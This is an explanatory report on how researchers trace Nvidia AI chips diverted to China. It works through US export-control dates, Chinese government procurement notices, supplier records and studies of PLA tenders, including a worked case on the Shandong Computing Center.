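# Tracing diverted AI chips through procurement records, distributor listings and seller statements

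## The export rules and what tracing a chip has to prove

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has refused applications by default. The chips have reached China anyway. Chinese universities and military bodies name them in public purchase notices, some as recent as 2026, distributors advertise them, and traders describe their stock to reporters. Journalists, nonprofits and research firms use this evidence to work out which chips went where, and some have also estimated the total. They are looking for diversion, which is the movement of a chip to a buyer or country that its export licence or the rules did not allow. The law has changed several times, so to recognise diversion they need to know what it allowed on the day a chip moved.

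### From Nvidia to the final user

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI systems. Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, which perform many simple calculations at once. To build an AI server, manufacturers mount several GPUs, often eight, on a board with fast links between them, then add ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling. The chips usually change hands as part of a server. Nvidia sells complete servers under the name DGX and supplies a multi-chip board, HGX, that other companies use to build their own. The export rules cover any system that contains a covered chip, as Nvidia (2023) told its investors, so they also apply to servers built with those chips.

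Nvidia sells many of its chips through intermediaries. In a quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) distinguished direct customers, including distributors, server makers, system integrators and some cloud companies, from indirect customers, who buy through the direct ones. A typical server might go from a maker such as Super Micro or Dell to a distributor, then to a small reseller, and finally to a university or a data-centre operator. Each company sells to the next and may never learn where the server goes after that. A pass-through company, which buys in its own name and sends the goods on to a hidden buyer, can sit between any two companies in this chain.

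A billing address is also poor evidence of where a chip is. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue from customers that invoice in Singapore reached $10.1 billion in mid-2025. But according to Nvidia, products invoiced there are "almost always shipped elsewhere", and US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there.

### The rules, chip by chip

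The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips over the limits are controlled chips. Nvidia has more than once altered a product to stay under the limits in force at the time, and these China-market versions have their own names.

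| Chip or shipment | Licence needed from | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| A100 to China | 26 August 2022 | General BIS rule issued 7 October 2022; case-by-case review possible from 15 January 2026 |
| H100 to China | 26 August 2022, before its release | As for the A100 |
| A800 and H800 (China-market versions), L40S | 23 October 2023 | The rest of the October 2023 rule took effect on 17 November 2023 |
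| L40, RTX 4090 | 17 November 2023 | |
| H20 (China-market version) | 9 April 2025 | Reversal signalled in July 2025; first licences in August 2025 |
| H200 to China | Since its release | Case-by-case review from 15 January 2026; first licence in February 2026 |
| B200 to China | Since its release | Too powerful for the January 2026 policy; presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip to a Chinese-headquartered firm outside China | 17 November 2023 | BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed the requirement |
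| Any controlled chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | 19 November 2026 | Exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting terms |

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that the A100 and the forthcoming H100 needed licences immediately, according to a company filing reproduced in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). This was six weeks before the first general rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates to 7 October 2022.

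Much the same happened a year later. BIS announced its second rule on 17 October 2023, to take effect on 17 November. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule already applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Anyone using only the Federal Register would date the A800's cut-off 25 days too late. The H20's date also comes from the company, in its spring 2025 results (Nvidia, 2025).

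The 800 series was the first generation of China-market versions. The A800, for example, was an A100 with slower links to neighbouring chips. Fortune (2023) described the October 2023 rule as closing the loophole that had allowed such sales. Nvidia then made the H20, which was "explicitly designed to comply with previous US curbs" (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs*, 2025). It sold $4.6 billion worth in early 2025 before the US began requiring licences. The Trump administration reversed course that July but kept the requirement, and began granting licences in August. In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia reported about $60 million in revenue under those licences.

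The H200 policy is the one most likely to mislead a tracer, because it makes some shipments of a powerful chip lawful and leaves the rules for others unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's US volume and that the buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory must test samples in the United States before export. The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Re-exports from third countries, transfers from one holder to another inside China, and sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad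 remain under a presumption of denial.

BIS first required licences for those Chinese-owned firms abroad on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements. This left unclear whether the older requirement still applied, which mattered for Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states that the requirement had applied all along.

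BIS's reading of the guidance is the official one, but FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that opposes the H200 sales, treats the guidance as a belated admission that Chinese firms had been able to buy without a licence for over a year. However, BIS also told bona fide data-centre operators that they need not stop using chips they already held, so a Chinese subsidiary's server hall in Malaysia, filled in late 2025, is a weaker case of diversion than a shipment to Shenzhen.

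The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for shipments to five countries that BIS considers at higher risk of diversion, and it formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule. It also covers rented computing, the paid remote use of chips in someone else's data centre. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in aggregate to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains this threshold, which equals more than 570 chips at the H200 policy's ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip.

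Before that date, a shipment to Malaysia or Singapore could be legal without a licence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that in one Los Angeles prosecution, the government said neither destination had required a licence when the goods left. The alleged offence concerned the goods' real destination. Arrival after the new rule took effect doesn't prove a violation either, because the rule gives some shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period.

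The Entity List is separate from the chip rules. On it, BIS names organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence, which it usually refuses. The October 2023 package added 13 Chinese entities involved in chip design, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It is easy to check whether a buyer is on the list, but harder to check whether it is affiliated with a firm that is. BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms in 2025. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) then suspended the extension from 10 November of that year, with the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS prolonged it. A sale to an unlisted subsidiary may therefore have had a different legal status in October 2025 than in December.

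### Old stock, licensed chips and diverted chips

An A800 in a Chinese laboratory today is very weak evidence of diversion, because Nvidia designed the chip for Chinese customers and they could buy it lawfully until 23 October 2023. Fortune, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Nvidia had filled its 2023 orders and was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. Servers last for years and resellers can store them, so a chip bought before the deadline could still be in use or on sale. An A100 that arrived before late August 2022 is weak evidence for the same reason, and an H20 is weaker still, because billions of dollars' worth went to China lawfully.

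The South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, which carried Reuters' findings in April 2024, reported that 11 little-known Chinese retailers had fulfilled orders for servers with restricted Nvidia chips between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024. Reuters could not determine whether the retailers had used stock from before the rules tightened. Nvidia replied that the tenders specified products "exported and widely available before the restrictions". That is a fair answer for an A100 or an A800, but not for an H100, which needed a licence before the first one shipped.

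Finding an H100 in China is therefore much stronger evidence of diversion than finding an A800. Exporting an H100 to China has always required a licence, and until January 2026 applications faced a presumption of denial. The January policy also covers chips less advanced than the H200 if they are on sale in the United States. An H100 found after that could in principle have been exported under licence, but the licences Nvidia has disclosed are for the H20 and the H200.

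Whether an H200 in China was exported legally depends on when and by what route it got there. Nvidia received its first licence in February 2026 and had earned nothing from it by the time of that month's annual report. The FDD brief recounts a hearing on 14 July at which the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed to Congress that Chinese firms had bought "a small quantity of chips". In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia put its shipments under the programme at less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. That is still enough to fill many server racks, so a tracer who finds an H200 in China in the autumn of 2026 cannot assume that someone smuggled it.

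Prosecutors allege that a Houston-based group was sending H200s to China in 2025, when no licence existed that could have covered the shipments. For later chips, the licensing terms still help distinguish licensed shipments from diverted ones. Every licensed H200 must be inspected in the United States before it goes on to the customer, and Nvidia pays a 25% tariff to bring it in. An H200 server that reached China from a warehouse in Malaysia does not fit that route.

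### Why the traces are public

Chinese buyers can advertise their purchases of restricted chips because the restriction is American. US rules bar Nvidia and its partners from selling the chips to China, directly or through third parties, but buying and selling them is not illegal on the Chinese mainland, as Reuters pointed out in the 2024 story. A Chinese university that needs a server publishes a notice, as it would for a microscope. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) collected notices from 2024 and early 2025 in which universities and a military logistics department explicitly named the H100 or H800, and in several cases the winning supplier too. Burgiss, who works for the data firm Exovera, concluded that the buyers behaved "as if no rules existed".

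American law treats some of the same deals differently. BIS claims authority over transfers of controlled chips within a foreign country, and under the January 2026 policy, licence applications for such transfers inside China still face a presumption of denial. A Shenzhen reseller who sells an A800 from lawful old stock may therefore break no Chinese law but still need a licence under BIS's rules. Investigators who call chips in China "illegal" need to say which country's law they mean, and whether they are referring to the export or the resale.

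The openness is also uneven. People who move chips across borders risk American prosecution, and US prosecutors describe relabelled boxes and buyers who were not what they seemed. Sellers and buyers inside China have much less to hide. There are therefore fewer public traces of the step that matters most legally, when a chip leaves a country it should have stayed in.

Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that the Chinese government had also restricted purchases of H200s, even those made under American licences. If few public notices from that year mention H200s, the reason may be that Beijing put pressure on buyers, so their scarcity would be weak evidence that the American controls had worked.

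### The six questions

A claim that someone diverted a chip consists of several smaller claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next. An invented case about a single H100 makes them easier to separate. The chip is one of eight in a server that a university in central China wants for a language-model laboratory in the spring of 2025.

1. Did a buyer seek the chip? The university publishes a tender, a notice inviting suppliers to bid, for one server with eight H100s. That is good evidence of what it wanted on the day. It may yet withdraw the tender or settle for something else.

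2. Did the buyer choose a supplier? In April an award notice names a small trading company in Shenzhen, with a price. There is now a second party to look into, and the price can be compared with the going rate. The trader may have bid without having a server in hand.

3. Did the supplier deliver? Neither notice can settle this. The trader might fail to find the machine, and the university might cancel without announcing it. An acceptance record would help, or a photograph of the installed server, or a research paper whose authors report training a model on it. Had the university signed up for rented computing, no chip would come to the campus at all.

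4. Was it a controlled version? The tender specified an H100, but the trader could hand over H800s, or cards with altered labels. What the university asked for is weaker evidence here than a serial number or a software readout from the machine itself.

5. Did it leave lawfully? Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sold the machine in January 2025 to a data-centre company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent. If the maker had no reason to expect it to go further, that sale needed no licence. Sending the server on to Shenzhen in March did. An outsider seldom sees the licence records and has to argue from model, date and route, and for an H100 in 2025 that argument is strong. Put A800s in the same server, keep the notices, the trader and the campus as they are, and a lawful export in mid-2023 becomes quite possible.

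6. Who uses it? The laboratory does, presumably. It may also share the server with a company that sponsors its research, or with a military institute, and either might be on the Entity List. The chip's address does not exclude remote users. BIS recognised as much in the H200 policy, which obliges exporters to list remote users in China and a handful of other countries before a licensed chip ships.

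## How Chinese procurement notices are published, searched and read

Chinese universities and state institutes publish what they buy because the law requires it. The *Government Procurement Law* (National People's Congress, 2002) covers state bodies, public institutions and public organisations when they spend budget money on goods in an official catalogue or on purchases above a set value. Such spending came to 3.3 trillion yuan in 2025, according to *我国拟修改政府采购法 系统完善政府采购体制机制* (申, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. AI servers are a tiny part of that total. To find them and judge what a missing detail means, a tracer has to know which documents a purchase produces and what each should contain.

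### From tender to acceptance

The standard method is an open tender. The buyer, or an agency working for it, publishes a notice and gives suppliers at least 20 days to bid. The buyer can also negotiate with several suppliers, ask for quotations, or buy directly if only one supplier can provide the goods. A panel ranks the offers, and the buyer normally takes the highest-ranked one. The rules on what becomes public come mainly from the State Council's *中华人民共和国政府采购法实施条例* (2015), which implements the Government Procurement Law. The rules on publishing altered contracts come from the Ministry of Finance's notice on transparency, *财政部办公厅关于进一步提高政府采购透明度和采购效率相关事项的通知* (2023).

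| Stage | What becomes public | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Notice and budget | At least 20 days before bidding closes |
| Award | Supplier's name and address; total price; model, quantity and unit price of the main goods; the tender documents | Within 2 working days of the choice |
| Contract | The text, without state or commercial secrets | Within 2 working days of signing |
| Contract change | The clauses that changed and the new text | Within 2 working days of the change |
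| Acceptance | Nothing for ordinary goods; results for services to the public | |

The award notice is usually the most useful of these because it must give the chip's model. The regulations forbid buyers to specify a brand or write requirements that point to one product, so a careful buyer describes the chip in the tender by its performance. Buyers do not always follow this rule. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, lists a tender in which Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s by name.

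When the goods arrive, the buyer has to check them against the contract and write an acceptance report that covers every technical requirement. For large or complex purchases, the law also calls for a state-recognised testing body to take part. The acceptance report would show that a server arrived and probably which chips were in it. The buyer must keep the report for at least 15 years, but no rule requires buyers to publish reports for ordinary goods, so outside researchers often cannot see this evidence of delivery.

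Under the Ministry of Finance's order on publishing government procurement information, *政府采购信息发布管理办法* (2019), central bodies post their notices on the China Government Procurement Network and local bodies post theirs on its provincial branches. Universities also post notices on their own websites. Reuters found an award for two H200s on Northwestern Polytechnical University's site, as reported in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The PLA, China's armed forces, buys under separate rules issued by the Central Military Commission and has its own bidding portal. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the corporate-data company WireScreen, draws on more than 3,800 military and government records.

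### What the buyer has to check about a supplier

A supplier must be able to take on legal obligations and perform the contract. It must also have sound accounts, a record of paying taxes and social insurance, and no major breach of law in the previous three years. The regulations define a major breach as one that led to a criminal penalty or a heavy administrative penalty, such as the loss of a licence or a large fine. The supplier proves all this with a business licence, financial and tax papers, and a written declaration about its legal record. Individual tenders add little to these conditions. For example, 上海市群星职业技术学校, a vocational school in Shanghai, asked bidders for its 2026 media-training centre to meet the statutory conditions and pass a check on Credit China, a state website that records business misconduct.

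None of these checks covers American export law or how the goods entered China. A trader with a clean Chinese record can pass all of them and still have no authorisation from Nvidia. Some buyers demand more, such as Tsinghua University, which asked for a letter of authorisation from the manufacturer in a request for servers. But the server described in that request is a Chinese brand, so the letter could come from the server maker without showing where the GPUs came from.

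Public buyers must choose domestic products unless China has none available on reasonable terms, and in Guangdong province they need approval from a city-level or higher finance department to buy imports, under the Guangdong Provincial People's Congress' *广东省实施《中华人民共和国政府采购法》办法* (2009). A server assembled in China can look domestic on paper even if it contains American GPUs. WireScreen reports that military units frequently asked for Nvidia chips in approved Chinese-brand machines from Sugon or Inspur, so that the purchase looked like one of a domestic server. Filtering notices for foreign brands will miss these purchases.

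### How to search the notices

Researchers start with a set of notices from a fixed period. C4ADS, for example, used contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Fixing the dates lets others repeat the search and keeps researchers from extending the period until they find a striking case. The set should include attachments, because the notice itself often gives only a project title and a sum, while the chip appears in the requirements chapter of the tender file or in the itemised price list attached to the contract.

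Spelling is the main difficulty in searching for model names. Officials type the names by hand, with or without spaces, and may write Nvidia in English or Chinese. Some names also belong to unrelated products, so a researcher has to read every hit. Even a thorough search by name finds only a minority of cases. In WireScreen's collection, about 540 of the 3,800 records, or roughly one in seven, name a specific chip.

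A search by technical specification can catch some of the others. The Tsinghua request, *服务器、工作站、集群方案比选文件*, lists only 192 GB of memory, 309.6 trillion operations per second and 43,000 CUDA cores for the graphics cards. CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, so the manufacturer is clear. Dividing the memory and core count by four gives 48 GB and about 10,750 cores per card, so the cards are probably RTX A6000s, workstation cards less powerful than the A100. But the listed speed is about what Nvidia advertises for a single A6000, so whoever wrote the request seems to have mixed totals with per-card figures.

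Some specifications match several chips. A requirement for 80 GB of memory fits the A100, A800, H100 and H800. The A100 and A800 differ only in the speed of the links between cards, which is 600 gigabytes per second for the A100 and 400 for the A800, and many notices leave it out. A requirement for 141 GB is much more distinctive, and fits the H200.

Chips are also hard to identify within larger purchases. C4ADS found restricted GPUs in orders that covered many products and vendors. One award, for a medical AI platform at Peking University, consists of a single lot with an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server. The Shanghai vocational school's tender covers high-performance graphics equipment, multimedia terminals and AI modules under a quantity of "1" and a budget of 3.2 million yuan, so the budget is not a measure of GPU spending. Itemised price lists can separate the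 parts, but their place-of-origin column refers to the whole machine, so an American-brand computer assembled in Wuhan is listed as a product of Wuhan.

One purchase can leave half a dozen records: a tender, a correction, an award, a contract, and copies of each on national, provincial and university sites. The project number is the best way to link them because the award notice must repeat it, but a purchase can have more than one number. The cover of Tsinghua University's *清华大学神经影像计算存储系统购置项目公开招标文件* (2026), a tender for a brain-imaging computing system, has two, one from the university and one from its purchasing agent. A program that matched records on only one of them could count the purchase twice. Where copies differ, the finance ministry's order gives precedence to the version on the national site.

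The researcher then sorts the remaining notices by stage and type. C4ADS marks each of its examples as an awarded contract or a tender without an award, which separates purchases from intended purchases. Rented computing needs its own category because the same server can appear in several customers' contracts.

Company registers help to identify the parties. Every Chinese company has a unified registration code that stays the same when it changes its name. This helps in tracing GPU sellers, some of which, according to WireScreen, switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a day. Registers also list shareholders, legal representatives and founding dates, which can link a small reseller to a larger group. A separate check is whether the reseller had Nvidia's authorisation at the time of the sale. C4ADS found that the supplier of four A100s to a state telecommunications institute was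 not an authorised distributor on 24 June 2026, but that was at least five months after the period C4ADS studied, and the firm's status could have been different on the day of the sale.

Finally, the researcher saves the page. An independent archive such as the Wayback Machine adds a date that neither the researcher nor the buyer controls. A screenshot is weaker evidence because readers have to trust the person who took it.

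### One notice in full: the Shandong Computing Center

On 17 June 2026 the China Government Procurement Network published the result of a small purchase by the Shandong Computing Center, which belongs to the same organisation as the national supercomputing centre in Jinan. Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, examined the purchase five months later in *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) and in a longer Chinese article, *（独家）美国列管的“济南超算中心” 今年仍采购英伟达AI产品* (2026). The reporters linked to an archived copy of the notice. Its address contains the tag that ChatGPT adds to links, so someone probably reached the page through the chatbot.

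The project title translates as a purchase of AI workstations and graphics cards for the edge intelligent computing team. The notice lists two products, "RTX5090", a high-end Nvidia graphics card with 32 GB of memory, and "DGXSPark" (normally written DGX Spark), a desktop AI computer. The supplier is Qiyuan Jiasu (Tianjin) Technology, and the brand column lists the company's own brand, 杙芯. The price is 148,500 yuan (about $21,000), and the quantity is "一宗" (one batch).

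The notice shows that the centre sought Nvidia products and chose a supplier, which answers two of the six questions. It does not show how many of each product the centre ordered, because it gives only a total price for the two products, without quantities or unit prices. Suppose, with invented prices, that a card cost 30,000 yuan and a DGX Spark 40,000. Two of each would come to 140,000 yuan, and three cards with one Spark to 130,000. Both would leave room for a margin within the total. The batch may also include computers to hold the cards, although the "workstations" in the title may be the DGX Sparks. An award notice should give quantities and unit prices, but this purchase may be too small for the rule to apply.

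There is no public evidence of delivery. The centre should have an acceptance report if the goods arrived, but it had no duty to publish one.

The order included a controlled version of the RTX 5090 only if it was for the standard card, which needs a US licence for export to China. Nvidia also makes two versions for the Chinese market, the RTX 5090 D and the RTX 5090 D v2. The clerk misspelled DGX Spark as "DGXSPark" and could easily have left off the D as well. Radio Free Asia concluded that the version was impossible to confirm. The notice also gives the reseller's brand instead of Nvidia's, so there is no part number to check. The DGX Spark is easier to assess because Nvidia's Chinese website lists places to buy it, and ordinary customers in China can do so.

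For an ordinary customer, the legal question would depend on that missing letter, but the Shandong Computing Center is on the US Entity List. The Commerce Department added the Jinan supercomputing centre in April 2021, with "Shandong Computing Center" as an alias, saying it had acquired American goods to support China's military. A researcher at DSET, a Taiwanese institute, told Radio Free Asia that the licence requirement for listed buyers also covers less strictly controlled products, and their resale inside China by a distributor who imported them lawfully.

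So the goods may have entered China legally and still have reached this buyer in breach of American rules. If the supplier delivered them without a licence, supplying the DGX Spark was as much a breach as supplying the graphics card, whichever version of the card it was. The supplier could have had an undisclosed licence, but that is unlikely because BIS applies a presumption of denial to this buyer. It therefore makes sense to check a buyer's aliases against the Entity List before spending days trying to identify a model number.

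The title includes a team's name, so the user is easier to identify than usual. It does not show what the team works on or whether anyone outside the centre can log in to the machines.

Radio Free Asia also looked into the supplier, Qiyuan Jiasu, whose website has the same company description as that of Sitonholy (思腾合力), a former Nvidia partner that the United States put on the Entity List in April 2024. Both firms give the same district of Tianjin for production and the same part of Beijing for sales, and they list the same customers in the same order. One industry commentator thought that Qiyuan Jiasu might be a new shell for the sanctioned company. Another, the columnist Li Houchen, pointed out that the public material shows overlap but no direct proof of common control. Copied website text alone would be weak evidence. Together with the matching locations, it justifies searching the shareholder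 records, but it does not establish that Sitonholy made the sale.

### What the notices miss

The law does not apply to purchases that involve state security or state secrets, and agencies can remove secrets from the contracts they do publish. Military buyers have even more discretion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020, and described its source as "what limited information the Chinese military chooses to publish". Chips in the most sensitive programmes are probably the least likely to appear in public records, so those records are a poor guide to how the military divides its computing power between weapons work and office work.

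The absence of private companies from procurement notices is a larger gap. The procurement law concerns public money, so an internet company that fills a data centre with smuggled servers has no duty to announce the purchase. C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips in six and a half months of university and institute contracts, the number in seven ordinary eight-chip servers. Small public purchases can also go unannounced if they are outside the catalogue and below the threshold.

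A draft revision of China's Government Procurement Law, which the legislature first considered on 23 June 2026, would bring small purchases under a simplified procedure. The text, hosted by NPC Observer as *中华人民共和国政府采购法(修订草案)* (2026), leaves the government to write that procedure, so it is unclear whether more notices would be published. The law already exempts commercial secrets from publication, and the draft would also exempt state secrets and anything else that other laws protect. Acceptance results for ordinary goods would remain unpublished.

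Other notices are public but give little detail. 广西政府采购云平台's *中医药人工智能研究中心计算服务器采购招标公告* (2026), a tender on the Guangxi region's procurement platform, invites bids to supply a server to a centre that applies AI to traditional Chinese medicine. The budget is 3.75 million yuan, and the purchase is described as "one computing system" with a scheduling platform, a switch and installation. Suppliers have to register to download the details. The machine could contain Nvidia chips or Chinese ones. The vagueness alone doesn't suggest concealment, because the rules discourage buyers from naming brands. The tender documents should become public with the award, so the platform is worth checking again a few months later.

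Failed tenders, by contrast, can inflate counts. The law annuls a tender if fewer than three qualified suppliers respond, if every offer exceeds the budget, or if the buyer cancels the project. Unless the project has been cancelled, the buyer then has to start again, and the second notice looks like a second purchase. It may have a new number and a slightly different specification, so a researcher has to compare buyer, budget and wording by eye. This problem is likely to be worse for restricted chips than for ordinary goods such as desks, because fewer suppliers can get the chips. WireScreen reads the failed tenders and supplier shortages in its records as signs that export controls caused real difficulty. A researcher who counts each attempt as a purchase would mistake evidence of that difficulty for evidence that buyers got the chips.

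Notices can also disappear. The finance ministry's order forbids the official sites to delete or alter them without authorization, but it permits authorized removal and may not cover a university's own website. A portal can also become inaccessible from outside China. Researchers who keep private copies avoid losing the evidence, but their readers may not be able to check it. For several of the purchases it describes, C4ADS cites documents in its own holdings, "available upon request".

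## Military tenders for Nvidia chips

The PLA advertises some of its AI purchases to attract bids from companies outside the traditional defence industry, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). The study is one of three that use military notices to find out whether the PLA is getting American AI chips. All three found that the PLA asked for them, but it is much harder to establish how many it received.

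### Contracts from before the controls

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published in 2022, is the oldest study and is useful mainly as a baseline, because it covers 2020, when the United States had no general controls on AI chips. CSET searched 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies released that year, and found 24 contracts for 97 identifiable AI chips. The count includes GPUs, chips built for a single task, and field-programmable gate arrays, which a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. American companies designed nearly all of the 97 chips, and CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips of Chinese design.

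All the contracts went to seven Chinese intermediaries, none of which was on the Entity List or the separate US list of military end users. CSET concluded that probably none of the chips had needed an export licence, so the contracts are not evidence of diversion. They show that the PLA was already buying American chips through resellers when the resellers had little to hide. A reseller's name in a 2024 award is therefore not by itself a sign of evasion.

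The 97 chips are only those that CSET could identify. It could not see classified contracts or the chips inside finished AI systems that the PLA bought from universities and private companies. CSET recommended basing controls on what a chip can do, because military buyers were so hard to tell apart from civilian ones. The October 2022 rule did this later that year.

### CSET's wish list

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET assembled more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers picked them out of a larger collection with keyword searches and a language model. A model also translated the documents and extracted project details. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

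The study is large and covers drones, virtual reality, data collection and much else, but it is of limited help with chips. Probasco and colleagues left most semiconductor requests for later work and gave no chip count, though they reported evidence that the PLA was seeking chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. They also withheld citations to individual requests because the documents were sensitive and no longer online, so readers can ask them about sources but cannot look up the notices.

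The requests do not show what the PLA adopted. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments that might well fail. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* describes a companion set of 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. That is about a third of the number of requests, but the share of requests that led to contracts could be a good deal higher, because the PLA can publish a request without publishing the award.

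In an April 2026 follow-up, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick reported hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Only some were for controlled chips. In May 2025, for example, a PLA research laboratory requested 16 H100s, and a notice two months later was for a server with H20s. The H100 request is much stronger evidence that a buyer wanted diverted chips, since many H20s had reached China lawfully. Most of the requests were for hardware to install on site, though a few PLA units wanted to rent computing.

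Burgiss had already found two military notices for H100s. One, from July 2024, was for servers with four of the chips. The other, from January 2025, included a server with eight, and the buyer asked for "genuine licensed products". This presumably meant authentic goods, because the US was very unlikely to license such a sale. Both were notices of intent to buy, so the military had not yet chosen a supplier.

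### WireScreen's count

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) presents the largest collection of chip purchases among the three studies. It is based on *Processing Power*, a report that John Costello, a former White House cyber official, wrote for WireScreen. The report covers about 3,800 records from 2019 to 2025 and examines 20 purchases in detail, using company records to trace the suppliers. About 540 of the records name a specific accelerator (an AI chip or a card built around one), and WireScreen gives counts for four Nvidia models among them.

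| Chip | Records | Export to ordinary Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | No licence needed until 26 August 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | No licence needed until 23 October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Licence always needed |
| H800 | 17 | No licence needed until 23 October 2023 |

The four counts add up to 322, so at least 218 of the 540 records name none of these chips. The number is higher if some records name two of them. These records may well concern older or weaker products that the general rules never covered, so 540 is not a count of attempts to buy controlled chips.

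The period begins more than three years before the first controls, so some of the A100 records could describe purchases that were lawful at the time. WireScreen places the 70 A800 records within the roughly twelve months when Nvidia could sell that chip to China. These records are good evidence of military demand, but weak evidence of diversion unless the buyer was on the Entity List, as some were. The 58 H100 records are the strongest evidence of diversion.

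The number of chips a record represents also varies widely. The largest contract in the collection, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), was for a computing cluster of 474 nodes at the National University of Defense Technology. A node is one server, which may hold eight GPUs or none. The Wire China, a news magazine, took a much smaller example from the report. In late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan that included four Nvidia workstations, which a search limited to computer purchases would have missed.

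Accounts of the main figure differ. According to WireScreen's announcement and The Wire China, the 540 records name models. But The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes more than 500 instances in which military units sought Nvidia chips "either by name or technical specification", and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* repeats this version. This matters because a specification, such as 80 GB of memory, can fit both an H100 and an A800. WireScreen's own wording deserves more weight than a newspaper's summary, but anyone who uses the figure should check how the report sorted the records.

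### Failed tenders, Chinese servers and 374 suppliers

Costello argues that the controls made it harder for the PLA to buy American chips, but that the PLA found ways to get them anyway.

For the first part, he relies on failed tenders. His main example is the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the Cyberspace Force, the PLA branch responsible for cyberwarfare. The United States put the institute on the Entity List in 2019. After the 2022 and 2023 controls, some of its tenders for American AI hardware ended without a purchase, and it had to relist them in another form. Costello told The New York Times that the military needed about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and partly by using new kinds of suppliers.

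Tenders also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a low budget, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a worldwide rush for AI servers at about the time the controls began. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know how often the same buyers' tenders for Nvidia chips failed before the controls, and how often their tenders for Chinese hardware failed afterwards. If an institute first asks for A100s and then settles for a slower chip in its second notice, a shortage of A100s is the likely reason. If it asks for the same chip with a bigger budget, the problem was probably the price, which the controls may also have raised.

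Cheung reached a similar conclusion from procurement records in *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington policy institute. The study found that the controls "imposed meaningful constraints until January 2026". This makes Costello's reading more plausible, but it also slightly weakens the second part of his argument, because the PLA got no chips from tenders that failed for lack of them.

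The second part rests largely on how the PLA bought Nvidia chips. Costello describes the chips as "disguised" in the approved Sugon and Inspur servers that military units often asked for. That may be too strong, because Inspur had worked with Nvidia since 2009, and its servers with Nvidia GPUs were normal commercial products until the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2023. A notice that names the GPU also does little to hide it. The units more likely asked for these servers to satisfy a rule that favours Chinese brands.

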